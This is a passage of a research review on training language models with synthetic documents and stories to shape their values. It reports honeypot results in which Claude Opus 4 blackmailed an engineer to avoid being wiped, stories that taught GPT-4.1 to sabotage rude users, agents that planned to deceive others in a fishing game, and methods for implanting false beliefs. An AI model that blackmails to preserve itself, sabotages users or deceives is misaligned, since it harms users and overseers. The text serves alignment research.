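Three people who worked on Model Spec midtraining also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's report on its own safety training. The report's main tests are honeypots, staged situations that offer the model an unethical way to reach a goal. In the best known, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

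Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on a small set of generic chats. Neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model that was not trained on the documents. If the target rate is zero, that is an uptake of 0.71.

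Since the chats were generic, the documents reduced blackmail without matching fine-tuning. However, the stories were close to demonstrations. They narrated the AI's decisions and the reasons for them, and many were about situations as ordinary as a difficult conversation with a user. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues wrote the stories to show good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they aren't sure this mattered and think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

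In one series of models, the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25% with more than 300 million tokens of documents, and it was still falling at 350 million. OpenAI's null result came from a similar amount of text. The two findings partly agree, because the blackmail scenario was one of the few chat tests on which OpenAI's stories about good AIs also helped. Anthropic also reports that documents and high-quality chats together improved every measure in a broader automated assessment.

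The documents that worked best imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might write about their country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues also turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents did better than models trained on the chats on tests of factual recall and hallucination, but only slightly better on open questions about values.

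The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had partly internalised the constitution and not just memorised it. But the models also differed in how much text they were trained on, and more text could have produced the correlation by improving recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

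### Examples that explain their reasons

Anthropic had first tried training on demonstrations alone. It generated tens of thousands of honeypots very similar to those in the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced its misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues then generated the answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant took the same actions in these examples as before, but now discussed its values instead of just ignoring the temptation. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

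A third dataset reached about the same level with 3 million tokens, 1/28 as many. In its chats, a user asks for advice on their own ethical problem, such as how far to let automated defences act on a power grid without human approval. The AI only gives advice and never faces a temptation itself. As the last step in making the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than before training.

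The two sets of experiments had different starting points, so these figures are weak evidence that demonstrations with reasons are far more efficient than documents. The demonstrations were used to train a finished assistant that initially misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three scenarios. The documents were used to train a base model, and the 65% is for blackmail alone. The experiments on demonstrations do show that an action without its reasons can teach a model surprisingly little. Kutasov and colleagues think that documents and demonstrations work best together.

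Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on close copies of the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such copies.

### What lasted through later training

To test whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One received only generic fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitution documents, and each was then fine-tuned on one of three kinds of data: generic data, high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, or examples of answering questions about the model's own values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning, and the versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout.

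This is weaker evidence of durability than it first appears, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which removed most of its documents' effect, was not designed to reward harmless behaviour. Nobody has applied OpenAI's kind of reinforcement learning to a model trained on Anthropic's documents, or the reverse. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

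Generic supervised training removed much more in a small study of animal welfare. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports in which concern for animals leads to better results. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Another language model graded both copies' answers to ANIMA, 26 questions about situations that affect animals.

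| Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards | After documents | After questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The last gap is not statistically significant. Most of the documents' advantage disappeared in the first 2,500 examples, when the document-trained model's score fell by 29 points. The rest disappeared because the other model improved by 10 points while training on data unrelated to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that this came from structural differences between the two kinds of chat data.

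The comparison also favoured the documents because the model trained on them had 5.12 million relevant tokens, while the other had 0.19 million. Ordinary fine-tuning did not remove every effect of the documents. They never mentioned humans, but the model trained on them remained more compassionate towards humans than one trained on documents about urban density.

In a related experiment, supervised training greatly reduced the compassion scores, but reinforcement learning from a model's feedback did not. Hu and colleagues also found that supervised training erased more of what their documents taught. The reason generic chats weakened the documents' effect much more here than at Anthropic is less clear. Anthropic used far more text and trained a base model, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh's main comparison used a model that could already chat. They suggest that training on the documents after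 chat training could also explain why their effects didn't last, while Tice and colleagues' did. The Gemini team's midtraining began to work after the team moved the documents ahead of the chat training, but it also changed several other things.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes the values in the training data from the first token. Its models followed their constitution better than models trained on the values only in midtraining, where the effect was minimal. They also made better choices on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, and they ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other models ranked learning and creativity first. Tice and colleagues, however, found that their alignment documents changed base models more when introduced late. Differences in the documents or the tests could explain the conflicting results, so it isn't safe to conclude that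 earlier is generally better.

### Pressure and contextual cues

A model that shows a value in calm conversation may still abandon it under pressure. Baines and colleagues report that *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, July 2026) found that documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but had weaker effects when the model had to resist active pressure or faced a conflict after supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic's documents helped in the agentic honeypots, which also put the model under pressure, so pressure alone does not always make such documents ineffective.

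O'Brien and colleagues found another weakness, this time in the limits that documents place on a behaviour. They gave the special mode meant to contain the bad behaviour an invented name, which they added to the model's vocabulary so that its only meaning would come from the documents. The limits partly worked: outside the mode, models that had learned to give harmful advice in German gave harmful advice less often, but still answered in German.

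They then tested the model on prompts with ordinary words in place of the invented one. Every prompt brought back some of the bad behaviour.

| Prompt | Harmful advice | Misaligned answers on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant" | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

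A model trained on the same harmful advice without the documents gave harmful advice 49% of the time, so the word "quarantine" cancelled the documents' benefit on that measure. Before the harmful fine-tuning, all four prompts had produced no harmful advice and only 2% misaligned answers on the other tests. The words therefore mattered only after the model had learned the bad behaviour in a similar-looking context.

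The format of a request could also act as a cue. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for giving harmful advice and following precise formatting instructions at the same time. Afterwards, adding formatting instructions to a question made misaligned answers more likely, even with the special mode off. There was nothing about formatting in the documents. The model seems to have learned the link because harmful advice and formatting instructions always appeared together in training.

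Inoculation prompting takes far fewer resources and did about as well overall. The developer includes an explicit instruction to give harmful advice in the system prompt during fine-tuning, then removes that prompt afterwards. This reduced harmful advice more than the documents did and reduced other misaligned answers by about the same amount. The documents did better in the simplest reinforcement learning experiment, where the broadest set worked in every run and inoculation prompting failed in at least one.

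### Repeating the cream cheese experiment

Baines and colleagues repeated the cream cheese experiment on six models. They trained each model on the affordability documents, the America documents or neither, and then fine-tuned each version with and without the cream cheese chats. This let them separate two possible effects of the documents. Documents that praise America could make a model more pro-American whatever training follows, or they could change what the model learns from the chats, which is what Model Spec midtraining is meant to do.

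The second effect is an interaction. If T is the strength of the trait, then

interaction = T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model prefers American products 20% of the time with neither kind of training, 25% after the chats alone and 40% after the documents alone (these numbers are invented). If the figure after both is 45%, the interaction is zero, because the documents added 20 points with or without the chats. If it is 70%, the interaction is 25 points, and the combination has taught the model something that neither part taught alone.

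These are the interactions that Baines and colleagues measured, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
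| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

The twelve interactions average about 0.06. Six are clearly positive, one is marginal and five can't be distinguished from zero. Nemo had the largest interaction for affordability and almost none for America, while Llama had the largest for America and none for affordability. Nothing about the method predicts this pattern. Each result comes from a single training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs, and some of the unevenness may be noise.

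The documents' direct effect on values was easier to find. In OLMo, Qwen and Nemo, the America documents made the model more pro-American on their own than with the cream cheese chats. A developer who only wanted a pro-American model could say the documents worked, but this result does not support the larger claim that documents can determine how a model generalises from a few examples.

This reproduction was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code was not available, and because Baines and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, which Li and colleagues had not done. The result is a good reason to doubt that the cream cheese effect is reliable across models, but not to think that the original measurements were wrong.

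### Mixing in examples that contradict the documents

Real fine-tuning data is rarely as consistent as the data in these experiments. Li and colleagues had tested fine-tuning data in which some examples violated the spec, and their results suggested that the documents made a model fairly robust to such examples. Baines and colleagues repeated this test on the workplace scenarios. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write an answer that violated the spec for each training question, then replaced a fixed share of the good answers with these bad ones.

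Qwen2.5 trained on the documents showed 6% misconduct with no bad answers and 31% when 2% of the answers (about 200 examples) were bad. With 20% bad answers, misconduct reached 67%, the same as in the original instruction-tuned model. Qwen3 was much less sensitive and returned to its original level only when 80% of the answers were bad.

The documents still helped at every dose of bad answers. With 2% bad answers, the Qwen2.5 model misbehaved 65% of the time without the documents and 31% with them, a difference of 34 points. With no bad answers, the rates were 44% and 6%, a difference of 38 points. The 2% dose therefore raised misconduct by similar amounts in both models and removed little of the documents' benefit. However, the model without documents was already close to its original rate of 67%, so it may have had little room to get worse.

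The method may also have looked more robust in the original paper because misconduct had less room to rise. That paper's graph starts at about 50% misconduct for the model with documents, before any bad answers, but its main results give about 5% for the same condition. The released model and Baines and colleagues' own training runs both match the lower figure. A curve that starts at 50% can't rise far before it reaches the original model's level, so it looks flat. The original bad answers were not public, and if the new ones broke the spec more bluntly, that would also make the new curve steeper.

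## Traits that the documents give to somebody else

Nearly all the documents in these experiments described an AI, and many named the model under study. Ordinary training text also describes millions of people and invented characters, and the Assistant behaves like very few of them. In the Brad Pitt example, the patient takes the medicine only after recognising himself in the newspaper. Experiments from September 2026 suggest that a model needs less than that, and that an Assistant can pick up a habit from stories about people, especially if those people otherwise behave much as it does.

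### One character among many

Researchers have often compared language models to authors or actors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) turns this comparison into a hypothesis about training. In pretraining, a model learns to write many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, because predicting what a character says next requires some idea of what that character wants and believes. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant.

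On this hypothesis, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. If the model trains on reply y to request x, the question is what sort of character would say y in response to x, and the Assistant should become more like that character. As a Bayesian update, this is

P(character | example) ∝ P(example | character) × P(character)

Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting by whether a training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to write insecure code when nobody asked for it. One such example raises the probability to about 9%. If the prompt asks for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the example doesn't change the probability.

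They count documents as evidence too, since a model can learn about the Assistant from statements just as it learns about the world. Their examples are Pangolin and the Nemotron model that writes type hints for evaluators. They overstate the Pangolin result, since models seldom or never answered in German in the standard test. The hypothesis can accommodate such failures, since a few thousand documents may be weak evidence compared with everything post-training has taught the model about the Assistant. But it doesn't specify how much weight a document should carry, so it can't be used to predict which descriptions will fail.

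The model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so it is likely to draw on the AIs in its training text when it plays the Assistant, including the bad ones. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of rogue AIs. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that post-training rewarded that goal. They therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. However, the misbehaving AIs in Tice and colleagues' documents did not always make the Assistant worse.

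### Bees and crows

In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers at Truthful AI asked which characters influence the Assistant most. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 on short stories in which one human character talks to another. One language model prompt produced the dialogue and a second added narration. In training, a user asked for a story without mentioning the habit under study, and the assistant replied with the whole text.

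The main design puts two rival characters in the same training set. 4,000 stories feature a helpful, polite adviser who starts talking about bees when the other person tells them not to do something. Another 4,000 feature a dismissive character who reacts to the same trigger by talking about crows. Half the stories of each type leave out both the trigger and the habit. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case bees are easier to learn than crows.

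In the tests of Kimi, another model played a user who asked for everyday advice and, after two rounds of conversation, told the Assistant not to do something. The Assistant took up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. It also took up the helpful character's habit more often than those of a sarcastic adviser, a saboteur and a peer who asks as many questions as they answer. The gap was smallest when the other character was a polite person seeking help, with about 30% for the helpful character and 20% for the help-seeker. Since the help-seeker has the user's role and the Assistant still took up its habit fairly often, a character doesn't seem to need the Assistant's role to pass on a habit.

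When a system prompt instructed the same models to be dismissive, they mostly produced the dismissive character's habit instead, although the prompt did not mention animals. The models had learned both habits in training, and the system prompt determined which one appeared. If the researchers had tested only the default Assistant, they might have concluded that it had learned little from the stories about dismissive people.

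The switch was gradual in a further experiment, where the rival was a helpful adviser with three peculiarities: sarcasm, numbered lists and a closing sentence in French. The researchers added these features to the system prompt one at a time, in two orders. In both orders, the rival's animal was more common than the ordinary helper's by the second feature, and the ordinary helper's animal almost disappeared once all three were present.

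A null result in the default Assistant therefore doesn't show that the model learned nothing, and the same was true of Hahm and colleagues' invented characters. A researcher with a null result could prompt the model to adopt a persona that resembles the described character, without mentioning the trait. If the trait still doesn't appear, the model may have learned it anyway, because prompts for a saboteur or a peer mostly suppressed the helpful character's habit and did little to bring out the rival's.

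Some of the difference between the characters could come from the writing. A language model that writes a dismissive character may also change the pace of the scene or how fully the character answers, and either change could affect how well the habit carries over. The researchers acknowledge this problem and avoid it in their next experiment.

### Yale sweatshirts

In that experiment, every story had a helpful adviser and a placeholder for each mention of a university. The researchers filled in the name last, so advisers from elite universities such as Yale and MIT differed from advisers from places such as Wichita State only in the name on a sweatshirt or a mug. When the other person said they were confused, advisers from one group began mentioning otters, while advisers from the other mentioned octopuses. The researchers again swapped the animals between the groups and averaged the results.

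| Model and training | Habit of elite advisers | Habit of non-elite advisers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| Kimi, low learning rate | 44.7% | 13.0% |
| Kimi, low learning rate, fewer stories repeated three times | 65.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi, high learning rate | 26.5% | 23.3% |

The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but its size does not. Changing the learning rate, which sets how large each training update is, nearly removed the effect in Kimi. In GPT-4.1, elite advisers had more influence in all six combinations of animal pair and writing style that the researchers tried, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. Richer narration widened the gap for otters and octopuses and narrowed it for the other two pairs.

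Nobody trains assistants to identify with a university. The researchers suggest that the Assistant may incidentally resemble people who do, for instance by being an expert on many technical subjects, or that representing it as one of them improved its performance during post-training. Deference to prestige is a less likely explanation, because earlier findings show that a source's credibility hardly affects whether a model believes it.

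The advisers could pass on opinions too. In another set of stories, they argued either that protecting future generations should be a top moral priority or that people alive today should come first. When the elite advisers argued for future generations, GPT-4.1 favoured the future in 54.8% of its answers to open questions, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random. When the elite advisers argued for people alive today, the figure was 21.1%.

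A second test shows why the random assignment was needed. The original GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused charity over another 16.3% of the time. Training on the randomised stories, which argued equally for both sides, raised this to 69.2%. When the future-focused advisers were the ones from elite universities, it rose only slightly further, to 71.8%. Someone comparing that result with the original model alone would have attributed a 55-point change to the universities, although nearly all of it came from training on the stories, regardless of which advisers were elite.

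### Harmful advice from human characters

If documents affected a model only when it recognised itself in them, stories about humans should have no effect on the Assistant. Another experiment used stories in which a knowledgeable character gives good advice until the person they are advising insults them. The adviser then stays outwardly friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. No AI appears in the stories, and the insults never mention robots or machines.

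Only 100 of the 6,000 stories used to train GPT-4.1 (1.7%) contained the sabotage. The resulting Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when a simulated user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time, so uptake was about 0.15. The test covered medicine, finance and other subjects missing from the stories, and each figure is an average over four training runs.

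Some of that 16% may not be sabotage. An Assistant might withdraw good advice after an insult because it takes the insult as a rejection of the advice. To check this, the researchers wrote fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, a user who once had a serious reaction to naproxen complains that the Assistant writes like a robot, then asks whether to treat a headache with acetaminophen or with ibuprofen, which could set off another reaction.

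GPT-4.1 trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never chose the dangerous option on this test. With 2,000 stories, it did so in 8.4% to 64.4% of cases, depending on the scenario. Kimi gave dangerous advice in 3.2% to 21.5% of cases after only 100 stories, although on the headache question a Kimi model trained on no sabotage stories also did so 12.6% of the time. The sabotage clearly transferred at the larger dose, but at the smaller dose of 1.7% the result depends on the model and the test.

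These findings are awkward for the Persona Selection Model. A story about two people at a kitchen table is equally likely whatever the Assistant is like, so in the Bayesian formula it should leave the model's picture of the Assistant unchanged. Mentioning bees when told not to do something is also unlikely to belong to any character that the model met in pretraining. The researchers say their results complicate the hypothesis, and they describe the transfer as pattern matching on the model's internal state. Let L(story) be that state when the trigger appears in a story, and B the behaviour that follows. Training teaches the pattern

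L(story) → B

and the model also produces B in a chat if L(chat) is similar enough to L(story). Helpfulness earlier in the conversation would make the two states more alike. The model doesn't have to draw any conclusion about who the Assistant is.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the stories teach the model about helpful people in general, and that the model applies this to the Assistant because the Assistant is a helpful character. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that models represent the Assistant similarly to helpful human professionals, which would also explain why human advisers have so much influence. This reply would be hard to distinguish from the pattern-matching account using behavioural experiments alone.

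The recommendation to supply good AI role models is easier to test. If the Assistant draws mainly on depictions of AIs, stories about AIs should influence it more than stories about people. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no significant difference. They give few details, so a proper comparison is needed before deciding whether to abandon the recommendation.

### Do stories with dialogue describe or demonstrate?

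Strictly, these stories are descriptions, because they never show the model itself behaving in the relevant way. But they are close to demonstrations, like the story about Tessel and the full disk, because one character asks for advice and another gives it, turn by turn, as in a chat.

This may explain why so little text was enough. The 100 sabotage stories contain at most about 100,000 words, a tiny fraction of what Hu and colleagues used, and their text raised cheating only slightly. The studies used different models and tests, so we can't use this comparison to measure how much dialogue helps. Still, it gives us a reason not to assume that 1.7% would be enough for documents that merely state a rule.

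*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) provides more direct evidence that form matters. Google's Gemma models became broadly misaligned when trained on question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from human-written documents on relevant subjects, but not when trained on the documents themselves. Pairs generated from random documents had a much weaker effect, so the subject matter also contributed. The generated pairs also differed from the documents in phrasing, so the result can't be attributed to the question-and-answer format alone.

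One story experiment comes closer to pure description. The adviser helps competently with spreadsheets in some stories and gives emotional support in others, and only the narration hints at which task they enjoy. In one story, an adviser's fingers pause mid-keystroke at the mention of the task. Two language models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any that stated a preference outright.

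Kimi then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 43% of the time after neutral stories, 66% after stories in which the adviser seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% after stories in which the adviser seemed to dislike them. With a target of 100% for the "like" stories and 0% for the "dislike" stories, uptake was 0.40 for the first and 0.63 for the second. The preference also spread to choices between logic puzzles and comforting books or films, which the stories never mentioned. The characters' words and actions were equally helpful in all the stories, so the model must have learned the preference from the narration.

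Traits also transferred without a chat format in training. The researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on the rival-pair stories as plain text, then used example conversations to prompt it to play either a helpful assistant or Fred, a bored friend who would rather be watching television. The assistant mostly picked up the habits of helpful characters, while Fred favoured those of dismissive and sarcastic ones. Transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories into text resembling pretraining data, which is closer to how a developer would use them.

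### Documents about the people who use AI

Documents can change how the Assistant behaves without describing anyone who resembles it. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about people who use AI chatbots. They started from 1,625 realistic tasks, such as a researcher surveying a field, and wrote four matching sets of documents that differed in whether the users mainly wanted to help others, exploit others, advance themselves legitimately or simply finish the task. They trained three models on each set of 12,358 documents.

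Training on the antisocial set, which describes users who exploit others, led the model to attribute bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests. No other model did so for more than 2%. Yet the same model also helped with malicious requests most often.

The models then played a trust game. The model has $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. After ten past exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the antisocial model sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. General caution about losing money does not easily explain this difference. The model distrusted the group in the documents even more. Given a record of ten fair exchanges, it sent $7.30 to a person but $3.70 to somebody described as a regular user of AI assistants.

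The choice of control matters here as well. With no record to go on, the antisocial model sent strangers less than the prosocial model did, but both sent more than the original Qwen. Compared with the original, then, documents about exploitative users appear to have made Qwen more generous. When the researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo, the results followed the expected order, with the antisocial model sending $1.10, the original $2.30 and the prosocial model $3.40.

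In a longer simulation, five agents fished from a lake that held 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubled, up to a limit of 100 tons. Five agents catching 10 tons each could keep fishing indefinitely, and groups of five original models did so in all five runs. The researchers then replaced one or all of the agents with models trained on documents. For comparison, they also trained a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AIs.

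| Subject of the documents | Groups lasting 12 months, one trained agent | Groups lasting 12 months, five trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Users who help others | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Users who exploit others | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| The same, with accounts of the AI's conduct suppressed | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Misaligned AIs | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The figures for five prosocial agents suggest that the users' motives don't explain every collapse. Training on documents sometimes made the models write document-like text or break the simulation's format, and brief reinforcement learning on tool use only partly fixed this.

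The agents' private notes show a clearer difference. In every run, a single antisocial agent planned in its first month to mislead the others. One decided to exceed the agreed limit by an amount small enough to pass for a mistake, then told the group it hadn't meant to. The agent trained on documents about misaligned AIs rarely made such plans and often described its own catch as cooperative. It also agreed with only 7.8% of the antisocial claims about users. The two sets of documents differ in much more than their subject, so the comparison shows only that these misaligned-AI documents did not reproduce the effect.

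The model might have cheated first because it expected everybody else to cheat, or it might have copied the exploitative users, much as the Assistant in the story experiments copied human advisers. Kumar and colleagues favour the first explanation, and the random device in the trust game supports it. They also found that pushing the model's internal activity along a direction associated with persona changed the amounts it sent by at most $0.09. But planning lies in the first month, before anybody else has cheated, looks at least as much like copying. The antisocial documents also raised the model's scores on psychopathy and related traits, so both explanations could be true.

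### Swapping the name

The obvious way to test whether a model treats a described trait as its own is to write two sets of documents that differ only in whether they use the model's name or another system's. Any difference in behaviour would then come from the name. No published study seems to have done this, although the university experiment shows that it would be easy to do with a placeholder.

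The nearest comparison is in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,400 documents that presented concern for welfare as good practice, and another on 5,400 saying that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The documents linked to AI made the model noticeably more compassionate towards animals. However, the templates for the two sets differ in more than the link to AI. The AI template states outright that the systems care about non-humans, whereas the other refers to "welfare considerations" and relies on the rest of the generation process to make clear whose welfare is meant.

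Models sometimes learn a trait even when the documents give it to an AI with a different name. *AuditBench* (2026) includes test models trained on documents about researchers discovering a habit in PRISM-4, the fictional AI behind the flattering model that Arcadia Alignment examined. Each habit had 40,000 documents. Measuring how much the unfamiliar name weakened the effect would require training the same model on the same documents with PRISM-4 replaced by the model's own name.

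The name might matter little if models barely distinguish themselves from other assistants. Across nine evaluations, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more flattering but no more specific to the model. But Kutasov and colleagues found that using Claude's name could change both the answers and the conduct of their models. A name-swap experiment would therefore need to test each model under its own name, under the other name and with no name.

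## Claims that are denied, implausible or seldom repeated

Even documents about the right AI can fail if they repeat a claim too rarely, if the claim contradicts what the model already knows, or if the text labels the claim as false. Most research on these problems has implanted facts about the world rather than dispositions. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F only has to use that number when a recipe needs one, whereas a model that has read about Tessel, the invented file-management AI, also has to apply the claim to itself and act on it even when that goes against its existing habits. Results about facts are therefore good evidence about whether a model learns a claim but weaker evidence about whether it will act on one.

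### How much text a false fact needs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 24 false facts, one at a time. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. From these they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

In tests with smaller sets, models usually began to side with the false fact somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible facts was already high on direct questions, while belief in the least plausible ones kept rising up to 40,000.

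Dispositions have often needed far more text than facts. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, it took about 59 million tokens to produce most of a small rise in cheating, and the blackmail rate in Anthropic's models was still falling at 350 million. The animal-welfare documents had a large effect with only 5 million tokens, though later fine-tuning removed most of it. These studies used different models and tests, so they don't show how much more text a disposition needs than a fact. But if a few million tokens are enough to teach a fact, a null result after hundreds of millions probably isn't due to the model failing to learn the claim.

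For the more plausible facts, Slocum and colleagues could train on far fewer distinct documents, repeated to keep the length of training the same, without weakening belief. Belief in the least plausible facts did weaken. For one of them, it fell from 80% to 50% when the model trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000.

Models trained on more varied documents were much better at applying a fact in other tasks, but their answers to direct questions hardly changed. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. With the least variety, every document paraphrased the original description. The pattern was similar for the fictional chatbots, where extra rewording soon brought recall to its maximum but improved behaviour much less.

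The documents also had to be consistent and direct. The researchers started with a poor set containing contradictions, vague claims and unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had a language model fix one kind of flaw at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more clearly both helped substantially, while making the documents more realistic helped much less. If this holds for dispositions, a developer should check that every document about Tessel agrees on what Tessel does before checking whether the articles read like real journalism.

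### Claims that contradict what the model knows

The 24 facts fell into four groups, according to how hard the researchers expected them to be to implant.

| Kind of claim | Example | When challenged | Told apart from true facts by a strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Never |
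| Event before it ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

Slocum and colleagues tested what they call belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They first checked whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. For the fact about cakes, these tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, or having a second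 model argue against the fact for four turns.

Models that had only read the false fact in a system prompt did well on the first kind of test but often abandoned the fact under pressure. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent of it. The exceptions mostly involved egregious facts. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to critique a text. A model can therefore act on an implausible claim in one setting and reject it in another, and a single test would show only one of these behaviours.

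The last column of the table comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, here to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted facts as true. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on a mixture of implanted and ordinary facts and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes classified all the subtle and egregious falsehoods as false. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, since a probe can detect some other difference, such as an unusual style in the documents.

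Before the model was trained on any documents, the researchers measured how much probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This predicted success fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor. With only 24 facts, neither result is precise.

A developer could run the same check on a disposition by asking the untrained model how Tessel would probably respond to a full disk. Plausibility might explain some of the differences in uptake between earlier experiments. Uptake was about 0.05 for documents saying that Claude always cheats, which contradicts much of a model's earlier training data about Claude, and 0.66 for documents saying that evaluators like type hints, which contradicts very little. But those experiments differed in almost every other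 way, and neither measured plausibility beforehand.

Claims about the model itself, unlike claims about golf, may also be contradicted by post-training, which gives the model thousands of examples of how the Assistant behaves. The implausibility of such a description therefore depends on post-training as well as pretraining.

### When belief does not reach behaviour

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) compares training on opinions with training on facts. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The models' answers shifted most on direct political questions and less as the questions moved further from politics, but the training still affected results on a separate task that measured gender bias. In the other experiment, models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy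 and medical overdiagnosis changed their sentiment on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on other tasks.

This seems to conflict with the bakery budgets, where implanted facts did spread to other tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that the oven temperature largely determines the correct recipe, whereas a fact about factory farming doesn't determine what to do about it. A model has to combine that fact with a value before the fact changes a decision, and the documents may not have supplied the value. Descriptions of an AI's character are closer to the factory farming case, unless they also give the model a reason to behave as described.

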